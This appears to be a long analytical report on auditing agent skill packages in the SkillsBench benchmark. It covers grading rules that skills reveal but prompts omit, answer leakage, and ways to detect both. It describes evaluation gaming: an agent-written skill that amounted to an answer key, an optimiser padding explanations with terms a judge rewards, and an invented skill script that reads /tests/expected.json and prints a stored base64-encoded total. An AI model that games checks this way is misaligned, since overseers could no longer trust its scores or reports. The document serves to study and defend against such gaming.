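Zhang and Long looked for grading rules that skills supply but tasks omit by comparing each task's prompt, reference solution, verifier and skill. They combined this audit with their reanalysis of 8,769 runs, grouped into 1,531 paired cells, one per combination of task and configuration. They found three tasks in which the prompt's requirements differ from those the verifier enforces.

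In earthquake-plate-calculation, the agent must identify an earthquake and report its distance from the nearest plate boundary. The prompt calls for projections from GeoPandas, a Python library for map data, but doesn't specify which projection to use. Every projection of the Earth's curved surface onto a flat map distorts some distances, so the choice changes the answer. The verifier accepts only distances within 0.01 km of its reference value, and the skill specifies the projection used to compute that value, EPSG:4087.

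To confirm that the projection mattered, Zhang and Long ran the official verifier on three answers that named the same earthquake but measured the distance differently:

| Method | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPSG:4087 | 3,878.27 km | Passes all eight checks |
| Great circle on a sphere | 3,552.98 km | Fails the distance check and scores 0 |
| Web Mercator, the usual projection for online maps | 4,152.56 km | Fails the distance check and scores 0 |

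The shortest route over a sphere follows a great circle, and treating the Earth as a sphere introduces an error of less than 1%. The accepted answer is therefore about 9% longer than the physical distance over the ground, and an agent that calculated the physical distance would fail.

This probably explains why one of Li and colleagues' agents answered 3,562 km and failed one check while passing the other seven. The agent seems to have had roughly the right location but used the wrong distance convention. Li and colleagues report that it used the haversine formula, which gives great-circle distances, and its answer is within 0.3% of Zhang and Long's great-circle figure. They consider that formula correct and attribute the failure to a wrong boundary coordinate.

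In protein-expression-analysis, the agent has to fill a workbook with Excel formulas. An Excel file can store a formula with its last calculated result, known as the cached value. Excel saves these values, but Python libraries that write workbooks often save only the formulas. The verifier reads only cached values, so a correct formula without one looks like an empty cell. The skill tells the agent to recalculate the workbook before saving it.

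Zhang and Long confirmed this with two copies of one workbook that had identical formulas in all 143 formula cells. The copy without cached values passed three of the six tests, and the copy with them passed all six.

The prompt for flood-risk-analysis doesn't define a flood. The skill counts a day as a flood day if its highest reading reaches the US National Weather Service's "minor flood" level for that station. It gives instructions for looking up these levels but doesn't list them. The verifier checks for particular stations and numbers of days, which depend on the definition.

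The flood case is the weakest of the three, because Zhang and Long inspected the code but didn't run the verifier on competing answers. Li and colleagues also describe the skill differently, saying it teaches the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, a standard way to estimate how often a river reaches a given level. The package may cover both methods, which would make it less clear which part raised the score.

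### How much of the lift is at stake

The three tasks have some of the largest lifts in the benchmark:

| Task | Cells | Without skill | With skill | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earthquake-plate-calculation | 26 | 3.8% | 71.2% | 67.3 points |
| protein-expression-analysis | 18 | 9.3% | 79.6% | 70.4 points |
| flood-risk-analysis | 22 | 1.5% | 69.7% | 68.2 points |
| All three | 66 | 4.5% | 73.0% | 68.4 points |

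They make up 4% of the cells but 17% of the summed lift. Removing them lowers the mean lift from 17.6 to 15.3 points:

$$\frac{1531 \times 17.6 - 66 \times 68.4}{1531 - 66} \approx 15.3.$$

Li and colleagues' official figures, which weight every task equally, give a similar result. Removing the three tasks would lower the average lift from 16.6 points to about 14.8.

The drop of 2.3 points probably overstates the effect of undisclosed rules on these three tasks, because removing a task also removes any real help that its skill gave. It may understate their effect on the whole benchmark, because the audit wasn't exhaustive. Zhang and Long haven't examined llm-prefix-cache-replay or dapt-intrusion-detection, where the lifts are about as large.

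They also caution that their findings don't show that anyone tailored the skills to the verifier. Recalculating a workbook is good practice, and they fault the verifier for rejecting a file that Excel would calculate on opening. In the maintainers' own trial records, 7 of 2,333 trials are flagged for suspected score gaming or grader leakage, but those records would not necessarily reveal these rules, because an agent that follows its skill has done nothing suspicious.

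SkillsBench's selection process may nevertheless favour tasks with grading rules that appear only in the skill. Reviewers reject a task if the skill makes no measurable difference, and supplying a missing rule can make a very large difference. An automated check compares the prompts with the tests, but these three tasks got through.

Reading the verifier's code can also produce false alarms. The verifier for weighted-gdp-calc contains the same setting for reading cached values, but it first runs a program that recalculates the workbook, so the agent doesn't need to save cached values, and Zhang and Long dropped the task from their list.

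In *SkillAxe*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) independently concluded that SkillsBench's verifiers check for requirements the tasks don't state, including recalculated formulas and exact decimals. They had a language model regrade Claude Opus 4.5's work on 77 tasks using the prompt, input files and output files, but not the tests or the skill. Human-written skills raised scores by 25.2 points under the benchmark's verifiers and by 19.6 points under the model's grading.

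The difference was clearer among tasks where the agent produced something to grade. The verifiers' pass rate on these tasks rose from 57.1% without skills to 75.5% with human-written ones, while the pass rate under the model's grading barely changed, from 91.4% to 90.6%. By the model's grades, the skills helped agents finish the work but didn't improve its quality.

However, a model without the correct values may accept wrong answers. Each condition also had only two runs per task, and the verifiers' lift falls to 21.1 points when *SkillAxe* averages partial credit. These results support the idea that hidden requirements inflate lift, but they give a poor estimate of how much.

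### Grading rules in generated skills

Generators can easily pick up grading rules that the task does not state. A source run that passed must have met every rule, stated or not, so a generator that records what the agent did may record the unstated rules without identifying them as rules. If the generator has access to the verifier's error messages, the message for a failed check may include the rule explicitly.

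The skill that MUSE wrote for adaptive-cruise-control contains advice on tuning the controller and the JSON file format that the verifier requires. MUSE's SKILL.md files have a median length of 310 lines, compared with 165 for human-written ones. Lin and colleagues say the extra lines cover details such as input and output formats, validation steps and "verifier-facing file conventions".

They don't say whether the prompts also state these conventions, so the conventions may or may not be undisclosed rules. Their audit for cheating didn't check this, so a skill could pass it even if it listed every hidden requirement of a verifier.

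Li and colleagues found a more extreme case when they had agents write their own skills. On fix-visual-stability, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 with its own skill, which it had written inside the graded environment, and 0.0 with the human-written one. The agent's skill listed every element label that the verifier checks. It also named the faulty components and the order in which to fix them. Li and colleagues reasonably call it an answer key, because it reveals much of the solution as well as the grading criteria.

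A generated skill can also contain a wrong guess about a hidden rule. In 3d-scan-calc, the agent has to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. One generated skill instructed agents to treat the scan's coordinates as millimetres, an assumption the human-written skill warned against. Two runs used the generated skill's script and failed, with masses wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days later, the maintainers changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well. If both readings were reasonable from the start, the human-written skill had revealed which one the verifier accepted.

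A rule that is correct for some tasks can overfit if the generator states it too broadly. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from RBioBench, a set of biomedical programming tasks. SkillOpt, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, changed an instruction to create summary files "when required" so that it applied to all tasks. The success rate rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on the test tasks.

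An earlier edit in the same run added an instruction for agents to check that all required files existed and had the right numbers of rows and columns. It raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. Changes this small may reflect only a few tasks, but they illustrate why the training score is a poor way to tell a useful check from an over-general rule.

### Tuning to a judge's vocabulary

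Hidden rules can concern wording as well as files. Wahi's system for reviewing contracts uses a language model as a judge to compare each agent's explanation of a defect with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain stock terms. Without any hint about this, the optimiser, which rewrites the agent's prompt to raise its score, made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms.

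The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The optimiser edited a prompt, not a skill folder, but a SKILL.md file with the same preamble could produce the same effect.

Wahi attributes the whole gain to vocabulary. The unchanged precision supports this, though it doesn't show that the original 23.1% was accurate. In another case, the judge failed a sound explanation because it lacked an expected phrase, so the first score may have been too low. Even if the second score was more accurate, the agent had not become better at reviewing contracts.

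Replacing the judge with a formula doesn't necessarily remove the problem. The same system scores quotations by the overlap between the agent's words, $A$, and the reference passage, $B$:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

A quotation passes if the overlap is at least 0.5. If the reference passage has 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, and the quotation fails. A skill that told agents to quote the whole passage, including its standard opening, would raise the score without helping them find more defects.

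### Putting the rule in the prompt

The most direct control is to add the missing rule to the prompt in both conditions and measure the lift again. Zhang and Long have released revised prompts for their three tasks but report no agent runs with them, so nobody yet knows how much of the lift would remain.

To illustrate what the control measures, suppose an agent doing an invented version of the invoice task gets the total right 50% of the time without the skill and 80% with it. Unless told to use a decimal comma, it does so 20% of the time, whether or not the total is right. When told, it always does.

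| | Without skill | With skill | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 0.8 × 1.0 = 80% | 70 points |
| Prompt that states the rule | 0.5 × 1.0 = 50% | 0.8 × 1.0 = 80% | 30 points |

Here the method accounts for 30 points, and the other 40 come from disclosing the rule. The scores with the skill should stay about the same, because the agents already had the rule. If they rise, some agents probably didn't read the skill or missed the rule in it.

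The new prompt for the protein workbook should say that the saved file must contain calculated values, without explaining how to produce them. Including the commands would move know-how from the skill into the prompt and make the skill look less useful than it is. The flood prompt should likewise define a flood day but leave the agent to find each station's threshold. The earthquake task has no such distinction between requirement and method, because the name of the projection is the whole rule.

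The control also needs more runs than SkillsBench's usual three per condition, because it compares two lifts and the noise in both affects the result.

Changing the verifier is sometimes easier. The protein-expression-analysis verifier could recalculate workbooks before reading them, as the weighted-gdp-calc verifier already does. This would remove the hidden requirement without adding to the prompt.

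### When a grader's convention is professional knowledge

Li and colleagues treat knowledge of the verifier's requirements as a strength. Drawing on ten tasks, including all three of Zhang and Long's, they advise skill authors to focus on "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer". This is sensible advice for a company whose reports always go to the same strict system, but it is less suitable for a benchmark that is supposed to measure expertise.

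Under SkillsBench's guidelines, a knowledgeable person should be able to solve each task from the prompt, without the skill. This suggests a way to distinguish real know-how from leaked grading rules. If such a person would meet a verifier's requirement without being told it, the prompt can omit it, and a skill that teaches it provides real know-how.

The protein task nearly meets this standard. A biologist working in Excel would save cached values without knowing about them. An agent that writes the file from Python has to learn about them, and that knowledge is useful in other tasks because other programs also read the saved values.

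The flood task is harder to judge. A hydrologist in the United States would probably know the National Weather Service's flood levels, but could reasonably define a flood by how rarely the river reaches a given height. Expertise includes knowing both definitions, but not knowing which one this verifier uses.

A seismologist would probably fail the earthquake task, because the prompt doesn't indicate that distances should be calculated in EPSG:4087, and the more accurate great-circle distance scores zero. Knowing which terms the judge rewards is even harder to defend as expertise, unless readers of the contract reviews also want those terms.

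This distinction also matters when agents are used outside the benchmark. Always recalculating a workbook will rarely do harm, but measuring every distance with EPSG:4087 could give a user an answer that is 9% too long.

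## Inspecting a skill package

A skill is a folder of files, so an auditor can look for stored answers by reading it. Most folders are small. Of the 767,430 public skill packages that Li and colleagues copied, 59.9% contained a single file and 86.4% contained five or fewer. Interpreting a suspicious line takes longer, because the same number could come from a textbook, the source run or the verifier.

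### An audit in seven steps

1. List everything the generator could read, including the prompt, the input files, the source run, any other folder in its container, the internet, the verifier's messages and notes from earlier tasks.
2. Extract the expected values, file names and identifiers from the task and its verifier, to use as search terms.
3. Search every file in the skill for those terms, then read the files.
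4. Find every branch in the scripts, and every command that opens a file or a web address. Work out what each branch tests and what it supplies.
5. Trace each constant to its origin.
6. Read the logs of the scored runs to see whether the agent opened the skill and how it used it.
7. Classify each hit.

The first step covers both what the generator could have opened and what it did open. For example, SkillEvolver's generator is allowed to read the training task's tests if it can't answer a question from the recorded runs, and the reference solution if the tests aren't enough. An auditor who finds a value from that solution in the skill can check the generator's log to see whether it opened the solution.

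The search terms should include intermediate values from the reference solution, since a skill can reveal most of the solution without including the final answer. The auditor should keep the list of terms where no skill generator can read it, because it contains the answers.

An inspection of every file includes hidden and compressed ones. A plain text search won't find a total inside an Excel workbook, because the format is a compressed archive. MUSE keeps a hidden file of notes, .memory.md, for each skill. Lin and colleagues explain that MUSE loads these notes with the skill but leaves them out of exported copies. An auditor who received only an exported copy could therefore miss an answer that MUSE's own agent sees. In a separate experiment on this memory, they told the agent not to save expected answers there. An auditor should still read the file, even with this sensible precaution.

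Tracing constants is much easier if the generator keeps records. *SKILLREVISE* requires a structured trace with every revision, listing the failed checks, their likely causes and the behaviour to preserve, but 26 of the 122 revisions in its GPT-5.5 run on SkillsBench lack a structured list of failures. If an auditor can't find where a constant came from, they should report its origin as unknown rather than assume the constant is harmless.

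The logs matter because a leak in a skill can't explain a pass if the agent never opened that skill. In Li and colleagues' runs with human-written skills, Codex with GPT-5.5 used the task's skill in 259 of 261 runs, but OpenHands with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used it in only 121 of 261. Logs can be incomplete. The Gemini CLI logs omit the agent's tool output, and the released files for some generated skills don't include the sessions in which an agent wrote them.

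The last step sorts the hits into five classes:

| Class | What the auditor has found |
|---|---|
| Stored answer | The skill contains an expected output, or a value that does most of the work of producing it |
| Ground-truth read | The skill tells the agent to open a file or page that holds the answer, or a script opens it |
| Task recognition | The skill identifies the benchmark task and then behaves differently |
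| Source-run assumption | The skill treats a path, number or rule from the source run as general |
| Harmless | The value is general, or the agent would have it anyway |

One line can belong to two classes. The auditor should list any undisclosed grading rules separately.

### SkillEvolver's checks

SkillEvolver automates part of this work by auditing each draft. The audit has ten checks, numbered 1 to 9 plus 2b. If a draft fails a critical check, SkillEvolver must revise it again.

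Zhang and colleagues classify checks 1 to 6 as tests for leakage in the content, and 7 to 9 as tests for problems that appear when another agent uses the skill. That division doesn't quite match what the checks do, since check 5, in the first group, concerns a missing script, and check 7, in the second, concerns a constant carried over from training. The table below groups the checks by the fault they detect.

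| Check | What it flags | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| **Leakage and overfitting** | | |
| 1. Framing | A name or description that borrows a business noun from the training task | Yes |
| 2. Literals | Training file names, field names or entities, and hedged numbers such as "typically < 2.5" | Yes |
| 2b. Script bloat | A script of more than 200 lines, which may be a bundled solution | Above 400 lines |
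| 3. Untraceable | A firm instruction that no recorded run supports and that isn't common knowledge | No |
| 4. Shape-bake | A fixed column, sheet or key that the script doesn't look up first, or three or more keyword branches | Yes |
| 6. X-ref | Any text of four or more characters that matches a training file name, field or value | Yes |
| 7. Under-abstraction | An instruction containing a value that varies between tasks, with no advice to derive it again | Yes |
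| **Usability** | | |
| 5. Coverage | A mechanical task for which the skill has no script | No |
| 8. Primary-action hoisting | Background text placed before the command that runs the main script | Yes |
| 9. Silent bypass | A main script that no agent ran, although most runs failed | Yes |

Check 2 covers hedged numbers because readers can mistake them for knowledge gained from experience. For example, a generator given only March's invoices has no basis for writing "Totals are typically below 50,000", even though it sounds like an accountant's rule of thumb.

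The usability checks matter too. On manufacturing-fjsp-optimization, a factory-scheduling task, agents stalled because they didn't know which script to run first. The revised skill put the main script at the top, and the pass rate rose from 20% to 100%. Check 8 came from that case. The paper is inconsistent about check 9. The table of checks describes it as a test for scripts that agents ignore, but a case study traces it to a skill that had lost a helper script, a problem closer to check 5.

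None of the checks targets scripts that open the verifier's files. Check 6 would catch the name of such a file only if the auditor counted it among the training files. SkillEvolver's generator can't open the scored task's tests, but it could still write a script that tries to open them at a guessed path.

A clean audit also doesn't mean the skill is correct. On invoice-fraud-detection, the first version of the skill scored 60% and the revised one 40%. Zhang and colleagues say the revision focused on a fault the first version had already fixed, and left another underspecified. A text-matching function treated "Vendor 1" and "Vendor 11" as a perfect match. The drop amounts to only one run in five, so it could be chance, but the matching error is real, and a leakage check isn't designed to catch it.

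It is also unclear whether a failed audit always blocks a skill. According to the main text, SkillEvolver chooses its final skill from the versions that passed, but the pseudocode chooses the version with the best training score from all of them. The paper doesn't report how often each check fired or how often it was wrong, so readers can't tell how much the audit contributed to the results.

### The fresh session

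SkillEvolver's auditor starts with an empty context. It receives the draft skill, the task instructions, the training data and the recorded runs with their scores. It doesn't receive the scored task or the conversation in which the generator wrote the skill.

A fresh session can judge whether a skill's instructions are clear better than the session that generated them. If SKILL.md contains the instruction "use the standard layout", the generator may still have the intended layout in its context, while a fresh session has to work from the text, as the next agent will. The fresh session also hasn't seen the generator's reasons for including a particular constant, so it is less likely to accept the constant uncritically.

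An auditor who starts with an empty context can't see the generator's log, which may show where a constant came from. If the generator copied 48,216.50 from a test file, the auditor can find the number in the skill but can't see that it was copied. A full audit therefore needs two readings, the first without the log, to judge the skill as its users will see it, and the second with the log, to trace the skill's contents.

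An auditor in a fresh session isn't fully independent. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiment with a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the auditor probably shared the generator's blind spots. It also reads the same recorded runs, so if every run happened to support a bad rule, as with the medical form, it has no counterexample.

### SkillsBench's validation agent

SkillsBench inspects skills when contributors submit them. Li and colleagues describe four automatic gates:

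- The required files have to be present and valid.
- The reference solution has to pass every test.
- A detector for AI-written text, together with a human label, has to indicate that a person wrote the instructions.
- An agent built with the Claude Code Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, looks for solutions leaking into the skill.

The fourth gate enforces the benchmark's written ban on task-specific content. At least one maintainer then spends 30 minutes or more on each remaining task, trying it with and without the skill and looking for shortcuts such as editing the input data or taking answers from the test files.

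Combining an agent with a human reviewer is a good design, because the agent can read every line of every submission and the human can judge what a line is for. However, the accuracy of this review is unknown. Of 400 submissions, 87 (22%) became tasks, but submissions were also rejected for other reasons, such as toy data and weak tests, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many leaks the agent found, let alone how many it missed.

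Some borderline material passed the gates, including the two quarters in the sec-financial-report skill and the undisclosed grading rules in three others. These are less serious than stored answers, and a reviewer might have knowingly accepted the quarters. But passing the gates is weaker evidence that a skill is free of leakage than the written ban suggests.

The gates also apply only to submitted skills. The generated skill for fix-visual-stability, which amounted to an answer key, came from a later experiment. Li and colleagues found it when they examined twelve runs chosen for unusually large gaps between conditions. Choosing runs this way is sensible for finding problems, but it can't show how common they are.

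The maintainers also record trial runs. Of 2,333 trials, they flagged 58 (2.5%) for problems with loading skills or for leakage into the no-skill condition, compared with the 7 (0.3%) flagged for suspected gaming or grader leakage. Flags are only suspicions, but the first group is about eight times as large, so an auditor should confirm that the skill and no-skill conditions actually differed before looking for gaming or grader leakage.

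### SKILLREVISE's manual audit

*SKILLREVISE* describes a manual audit of skills that its method had kept, the traces that justified their revisions, and the general principles that it had stored for later use. The sample came from SkillsBench, two other skill benchmarks and ALFWorld. The auditors looked for five kinds of leakage, each with its own test:

| Kind of leakage | Test that the skill or principle should pass |
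|---|---|
| Answers to the task | It is useful without the audited task |
| Identifiers from one task | It contains no fixed values that applied only once |
| Facts about the verifier | It doesn't guess at hidden tests or expected outputs |
| Overfitted repairs | Its trigger is a type of failure, not a particular task |
| Leaks in stored principles | It applies to a family of tasks |

The auditors applied the tests differently to each benchmark. In software tasks, a prompt often names the files to change, so the method may use those names while repairing a skill. Keeping the steps for one repository's patch, however, counts as leakage. In ALFWorld, a principle may describe how to keep track of objects but not where they were in one room.

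The auditors found no direct answer leakage, but they caution that visible feedback from a verifier can still encourage overfitting to its checks. They rightly call the audit a qualitative safeguard, since the paper doesn't report how many skills they sampled. Finding no leakage in 200 skills would be much stronger evidence than finding none in 10.

### False alarms and base rates

An automatic scanner can raise many hits without finding a leak. On AppSci-Bench, a scanner raised 348 hits, and human reviewers ruled out all of them. At a minute per hit, that review would take about six hours, which is reasonable for checking a benchmark. Publishing the 348 hits as suspected leaks would have been a serious mistake.

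When leaks are rare, most of the skills a scanner flags will be clean. Suppose 20 of 1,000 skills contain a leak, and the scanner flags 90% of the leaky skills and 10% of the clean ones. It flags 18 leaky skills and 98 clean ones, so only about 16% of the flagged skills have a leak.

Short values cause many of these errors. If a skill contains $n$ different numbers, the task has $m$ different expected values, and each is equally likely to be any of $N$ possibilities, the expected number of accidental matches is

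$$E = \frac{nm}{N}.$$

With 60 numbers in the skill and 50 expected values, there would be about 3.3 accidental matches if all were three-digit whole numbers ($N = 900$), but only 0.0003 if they were amounts in cents below 100,000 euros ($N = 10^7$). A match on 48,216.50 therefore deserves immediate attention, while a match on 750 usually needs more evidence. The formula will tend to underestimate false alarms from years and round numbers, because these are more common than an even spread would predict. SkillEvolver's check 6 is prone to similar false alarms because its four-character minimum lets through "2025", "date" and "total".

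A control helps separate possible leakage from the background rate. One leaderboard audit found gold paths, the locations of files in the reference solution, in 31.7% of the benchmark's issues and 28.6% of the controls. The background rate therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the matches, and only the remaining 3.1 percentage points might need another explanation.

A skill auditor can do the same by searching each skill for the expected values of its own task and of an unrelated one. If both searches produce about four hits per skill, the scanner is mostly finding common numbers. The unrelated task should have similar kinds of values, since comparing invoice totals with earthquake coordinates would make the background rate look too low.

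In the GPT-5.5 traces from *SKILLREVISE*, 207 of 208 diagnoses include "context pollution" and 181 include "false certainty". Those labels might all be correct, but "context pollution" is too common to help an auditor decide which skills to read.

### Leaks that a search misses

A search for "48216.50" finds the total only in that exact form. A skill could contain the same answer in many others:

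| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Different format | 48.216,50 or 4821650 cents |
| Paraphrase | "a little over forty-eight thousand two hundred and sixteen" |
| Calculation | A net amount of 40,518.07 plus 19% tax |
| Encoding | NDgyMTYuNTA= (base64) |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the correct total, which a script compares with the agent's total |

The formats and common encodings are easy to add to the search list. The fingerprint is less obvious, but the auditor can find it by hashing the expected values and searching for the results. Although a hash can't be decoded directly, an ordinary laptop can recover the total by trying all 10 million possibilities in seconds.

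A person has to read the skill to find leaked answers that are paraphrased or written as calculations. The tax example looks like a lesson in adding tax, and an auditor would notice the problem only by doing the calculation. An answer split across two files is even harder to spot. Running each script in an isolated folder with no input files also helps. If a script still prints a plausible total, that total must be stored somewhere in the skill.

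Some faults, such as the rule for leaving a form's fields blank, have no telltale text that a search list could include.

Auditors can measure how many leaks they miss by having someone else plant some. That person adds known answers to copies of 20 clean skills, using a mixture of the forms above, and shuffles them with untouched copies. If the auditor finds 16 of the 20, the detection rate is roughly 80% for leaks of those kinds. It may be lower for forms that nobody thought to plant. None of the audits in this section reports such a test.

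### No cheating found in 50 MUSE packages

In the MUSE audit, published in July 2026, Lin and colleagues manually read 50 packages for 47 SkillsBench tasks. They found no cheating, but they did find source-run assumptions in "a subset" of the skills. They don't say how large that subset is, though counting each kind of assumption would have taken little extra work once they had read the packages.

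Zero cases in 50 doesn't mean that the generator never cheats. If a share $p$ of its packages contained cheating, and the auditors always spotted it, the chance of finding none in 50 would be $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

The result is therefore compatible with cheating in up to about one package in 17. This upper bound treats the packages as independent, although some share a task. Counting the 47 tasks instead of the packages raises it slightly, to 6.2%.

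Imperfect detection raises it further. If the auditors spot a share $d$ of the cheating packages, the bound becomes roughly $5.8\%/d$:

| Share of cheating that auditors spot | Upper bound on the cheating rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 11.6% |

The packages also have to be representative of the population the bound describes. These came from one generator using GPT-5.5, on tasks it had already solved. They provide little evidence about a generator that has to produce skills for tasks it can't solve, where the incentive to store an answer would be stronger.

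The result is least informative about scripts, because only 4 of MUSE's 50 packages (8%) include any. Finding no bad script in four packages is compatible with as many as 53% of packages with scripts containing a bad one. Codex and Claude Code, which wrote skills in the same study, included scripts in 46% and 72% of their packages, but the audit covered only MUSE's. The other 46 MUSE packages are still evidence about instructions, though not about code, since an instruction in SKILL.md can also branch on a task or name a ground-truth file.

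Within those limits, this negative result is useful because wholesale copying of answers would almost certainly have shown up. If a fifth of the packages had contained such copying and the auditors had only a 50% chance of spotting each case, the chance of finding none would have been about 0.5%.

### A complete audit of an invented skill

The task is to total the March invoices. Its prompt says to write the total in euros to total.txt, and its verifier compares the file's text with "48216.50". An agent passes one run in five without a skill and five out of five with this one:

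```text
INVENTED EXAMPLE: invoice-total/SKILL.md

1  name: invoice-total
2  description: Total invoices that may contain duplicates.
3  Read /data/invoices_march.csv.
4  Drop repeated invoice numbers from the same supplier.
5  Convert each amount at the rate for its own date.
6  Run scripts/check.py on your total and follow its output.
7  Write the total to total.txt with two decimals.
```

```python
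# INVENTED EXAMPLE: invoice-total/scripts/check.py
import base64, os, sys
total = float(sys.argv[1])
key = "/tests/expected.json"
if os.path.exists(key):
    print(open(key).read())
elif "march" in os.getcwd():
    print(base64.b64decode("NDgyMTYuNTA=").decode())
elif total > 50000:
    print("Too high. Look for more duplicates.")
```

The first step is to check which files the generator had and which it opened. The generator had the prompt, the invoices and the record of one successful run. Its container also held the /tests folder. Its log shows that it listed the files there but didn't open any.

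Step 2. The search list contains the total in several formats and encodings, the names invoices_march.csv and expected.json, and the task's directory name, invoice-total-march.

In step 3, a search for 48216.50 finds nothing, but check.py contains the number in base64, along with the filename expected.json. The invoice file's name appears in line 3 of SKILL.md. The word "total" matches many times, but these matches are not evidence of leakage.

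Step 4 is to inspect the script, which has three branches. The first prints the expected output if the verifier's file is present. The second looks for "march" in the directory name and prints a stored value. The third warns about any total above 50,000. Only the second branch tests for a keyword, so SkillEvolver's rule about three keyword branches wouldn't flag the script.

In step 5, the stored value matches the output of the source run. The path to expected.json came from the listing of /tests. Neither the prompt nor any accounting rule mentions 50,000, and the only apparent basis for it is that March's total was lower. The source run also wrote two decimals, which the verifier requires but the prompt doesn't mention.

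In step 6, the agent opened the skill and ran the script in all five scored runs. The verifier's files weren't in the container at that point, so the first branch did nothing. The second branch printed 48216.50 every time. In two runs, the agent had already reached that total. In the other three, it had calculated 47,903.10, and it replaced that figure with the script's.

Step 7. The auditor classifies the hits:

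| Hit | Class |
|---|---|
| Base64 text in check.py | Stored answer |
| Opening /tests/expected.json | Ground-truth read |
| Test for "march" in the directory name | Task recognition |
| /data/invoices_march.csv | Source-run assumption |
| Limit of 50,000 | Source-run assumption |
| Rules for duplicates and exchange rates | Harmless |
| The word "total" | Harmless |
| Two decimals | Undisclosed grading rule, recorded separately |

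The ground-truth read stays on the list even though it had no effect in these runs, because it would work on any system that leaves the tests in place. The 50,000 limit had no effect in March either, but if April's correct total were 61,000, it could lead the agent to delete genuine invoices.

The skill fails the audit, so its lift of 80 points isn't valid. Judging by the logs, the agent would probably have passed two runs in five without the script, for a lift of 20 points, but five runs are far too few to distinguish that from zero. Lines 4 and 5 are worth keeping. The author should delete check.py and line 6, change line 3 to "read the invoice file that the task names", and ask the benchmark's maintainers to state the two-decimal rule in the prompt. The agent then needs new runs under the new prompt, with and without the repaired skill.

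## Running skills on changed tasks

An auditor who reads a skill can find only the faults that are visible in its text. The rule that made an agent leave boxes blank on a court form contained no borrowed name or number, and the calibration routine in the hvac-control skill looked like ordinary engineering. Both faults appeared only when agents ran the skills. Running a skill on changed tasks can reveal a fault even if the auditor doesn't know which line causes it. If the score collapses when the invoices change, something in the skill depended on the old invoices.

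Running a skill also shows how much a fault matters. A reader can see the path /data/invoices_march.csv in a SKILL.md file but can't tell whether an agent will give up when that file is missing or look for another one.

However, a changed task exposes only the faults that the change triggers. The script in the invented invoice skill warns about any total above 50,000 euros. An April total of 47,000 would not set off the warning, so the auditor would need a month with a larger total. Reading the skill first helps the auditor choose changes that test it.

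### Retained lift

Retained lift is the lift on changed tasks divided by the lift on the source tasks:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}}$$

In the first invoice example, the skill that teaches a method has a lift of 80 points in both March and April, so $R = 1$. The lift of the skill that stores March's total falls from 80 points in March to −20 in April, so $R = -0.25$.

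Each lift needs its own runs without the skill, because the changed tasks may be easier or harder than the originals. Even then, the ratio can mislead. Suppose the changed tasks happen to be easier:

| | Without skill | With skill | Lift | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source tasks | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 75% |
| Changed tasks | 70% | 95% | 25 points | 83% |

The skill removed a larger share of the agent's failures on the changed tasks than on the source tasks, so the retained lift of only 0.42 does not by itself show serious overfitting. Retained lift is low because the agent had just 30 points left to gain on the changed tasks. The share of failures removed, $(r_1 - r_0)/(1 - r_0)$, is worth reporting whenever the two baselines differ a lot.

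The ratio is also misleading when the lift on the source tasks is close to zero or negative. A skill whose lift goes from +1 point on the source tasks to +3 on the changed tasks has a retained lift of 300%, and one that goes from −3 to +1 has a retained lift of −33% even though its lift increased.

Selection can lower the ratio even without overfitting. If a generator writes five versions of a skill and keeps the one that scored best on the source task, part of that score is luck, and the lift will probably fall on any new run. The auditor should therefore run the source task again and use the new scores in the denominator.

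A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a skill is free of leakage either. A skill that states an undisclosed grading rule keeps its lift as long as the verifier enforces the rule. The safest practice is to publish all four pass rates next to the ratio.

### Which change breaks which fault

Each change tests for different faults. The table assumes that the auditor makes one change at a time and leaves everything else alone.

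| What the skill relies on | New data | New names and paths | Ground-truth files removed | New parameters or requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Fails | Still works | Still works | Fails if the answer changes |
| Ground-truth file | Still works | Still works unless that file moves | Fails | Still works |
| Branch on the task's name | Fails if the name stays the same | Loses the stored answer | Still works | Fails if the answer changes |
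| Fixed path or file name | Still works | Fails | Still works | Still works |
| Fixed column, threshold or decision rule | Fails if the new data break it | Usually still works | Still works | Often fails |
| Undisclosed grading rule | Still works | Still works | Still works | Fails only if the rule changes |
| General method | Still works | Still works | Still works | Still works if the method covers them |

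If an auditor changes the data, the names and the requirements all at once and the skill fails, the auditor can't tell which change caused the failure. A combined test is still a quick first screen, because a skill that passes it needs less follow-up.

The new data has to violate an assumption the skill is suspected of making. If April's file has the same columns as March's, a script that always sums the fourth column will pass. The auditor could add a tax column, or include invoices numbered 1001 from two different suppliers.

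Removing ground-truth files means removing everything that holds the answer, including results cached from earlier evaluations. Everything else should stay, including file tools, which Wahi's agents lost along with the cached answers.

Every changed task needs checking before an agent attempts it. The reference solution should pass the new verifier. If the data are new, the old accepted output should fail. If only the names are new, the old output should still pass once it is in the right place. A variant that fails any of these checks would make a skill look better or worse than it is.

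### VISE's 233 variants

One large set of changed SkillsBench tasks comes from Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VISE*, published in November. They made 233 variants of 81 tasks, of three kinds:

- 81 representation changes, which alter file paths, field names or formats.
- 71 instance changes, which replace the data. In a task about auditing software for vulnerable packages, for example, the variant has a different list of packages and dependencies.
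- 81 requirement changes, which add or alter conditions that an agent has to meet together.

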